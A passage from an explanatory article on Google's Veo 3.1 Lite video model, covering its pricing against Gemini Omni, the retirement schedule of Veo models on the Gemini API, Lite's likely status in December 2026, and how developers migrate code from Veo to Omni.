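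The greatest threat to Lite's position would be an API price for Omni 1.1 Flash-Lite, the model in Google Vids, but there is no sign of one. Google's release notes up to October 13 don't list Flash-Lite, and neither do Releasebot's copies of the entries dated October 27 to December 3. Google could have released it in the two weeks between, but later entries would probably have mentioned it.

If Google sells Flash-Lite to developers, it could easily cost less than Veo 3.1 Lite. For still images, Google charges half as much per token for Nano Banana 2 Lite as for Nano Banana 2. The same discount on Omni 1.2 Flash would bring 720p video down to about 3.5 cents per second. Free use in Vids doesn't undercut Veo 3.1 Lite in the same way, because a person has to make each clip in the editor, so software can't generate clips in bulk.

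### The retirement of the Veo models

Google announced in its June 15 release notes that it would shut down Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast on the Gemini API on June 30, which was also the day it released Omni Flash to developers. Veo 3 was the last stable Veo model on the API, so developers who stayed with Veo there had to use a preview version.

Google advised these customers to move to the Veo 3.1 previews or to the stable versions of Veo 3.1 on the enterprise platform. On September 5, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had updated its Veo 2 page to confirm the shutdown and give the same advice. Less than four weeks later, Google's documentation listed October 22 as the earliest shutdown date for the Veo 3.1 previews, including Lite. A developer who took the advice and chose a preview could therefore have had to move again within seven weeks.

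Omni's versions have also been short-lived. Google began redirecting requests for 1.1 Flash 14 weeks after releasing it, although it had called that version generally available. Lite had nearly seven months between its launch and its earliest shutdown date. A redirected request still returns a clip, in this case at a lower price, whereas a request to a model that Google has shut down fails. But a prompt that a developer tested on 1.1 may give a different result when redirected to 1.2.

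### Lite's status in December 2026

Google probably stopped serving Lite on the Gemini API in the autumn, but no notice confirms it. Google had not announced Lite's retirement in its release notes by October 13, and Releasebot's copies of those notes from October 27 onward don't mention Veo.

The best later evidence is oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of model retirements that draws on Google's deprecations page. On November 29 it listed no Veo shutdowns due before February 2027. Lite may have closed in October, in which case its shutdown would no longer count as upcoming, or Google may have withdrawn the October 22 date or moved it well into 2027. A developer can find out by sending one request to the old model name.

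Lite is more likely to be available on the enterprise platform, where it was still on the price list on November 30. Google Cloud lists it there as a preview with no retirement date, and Google's release notes contain no sign that Lite ever left preview on the Gemini API either.

### Moving from Veo to Omni

Moving to Omni requires more than changing the model's name, because Google offers it through the Interactions API, a newer interface for Gemini models and agents.

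| Part of the program | Veo 3.1 Lite | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview` | `gemini-omni-1.2-flash` |
| Request | `generate_videos` | Interactions API |
| Resolution | `resolution` in the general settings | `resolution` inside `video_config` |
| First and last frames | A starting image and a last frame | The `image_to_video` task with two images |
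| Correcting a clip | A new request | A further instruction in the same conversation |
| Billing | Seconds of video | Input and output tokens |

Developers therefore have to change the code that sends the request and collects the clip, as well as any code that estimates costs. Older sample code may also fail, because Google changed the format of Interactions API requests and responses in May 2026 and scheduled the old format for removal on June 8.

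Developers whose applications only generate clips can replace Lite with Omni and ignore its editing features. To offer editing, they have to track each user's conversation and decide how many paid changes to allow. They also need to retest their prompts, since a prompt written for Veo may produce something different on Omni.

A developer who wants to keep using Lite can make a smaller change by moving to the enterprise platform. They can keep `generate_videos`, but need to set up a Google Cloud project and use the model name `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001`.
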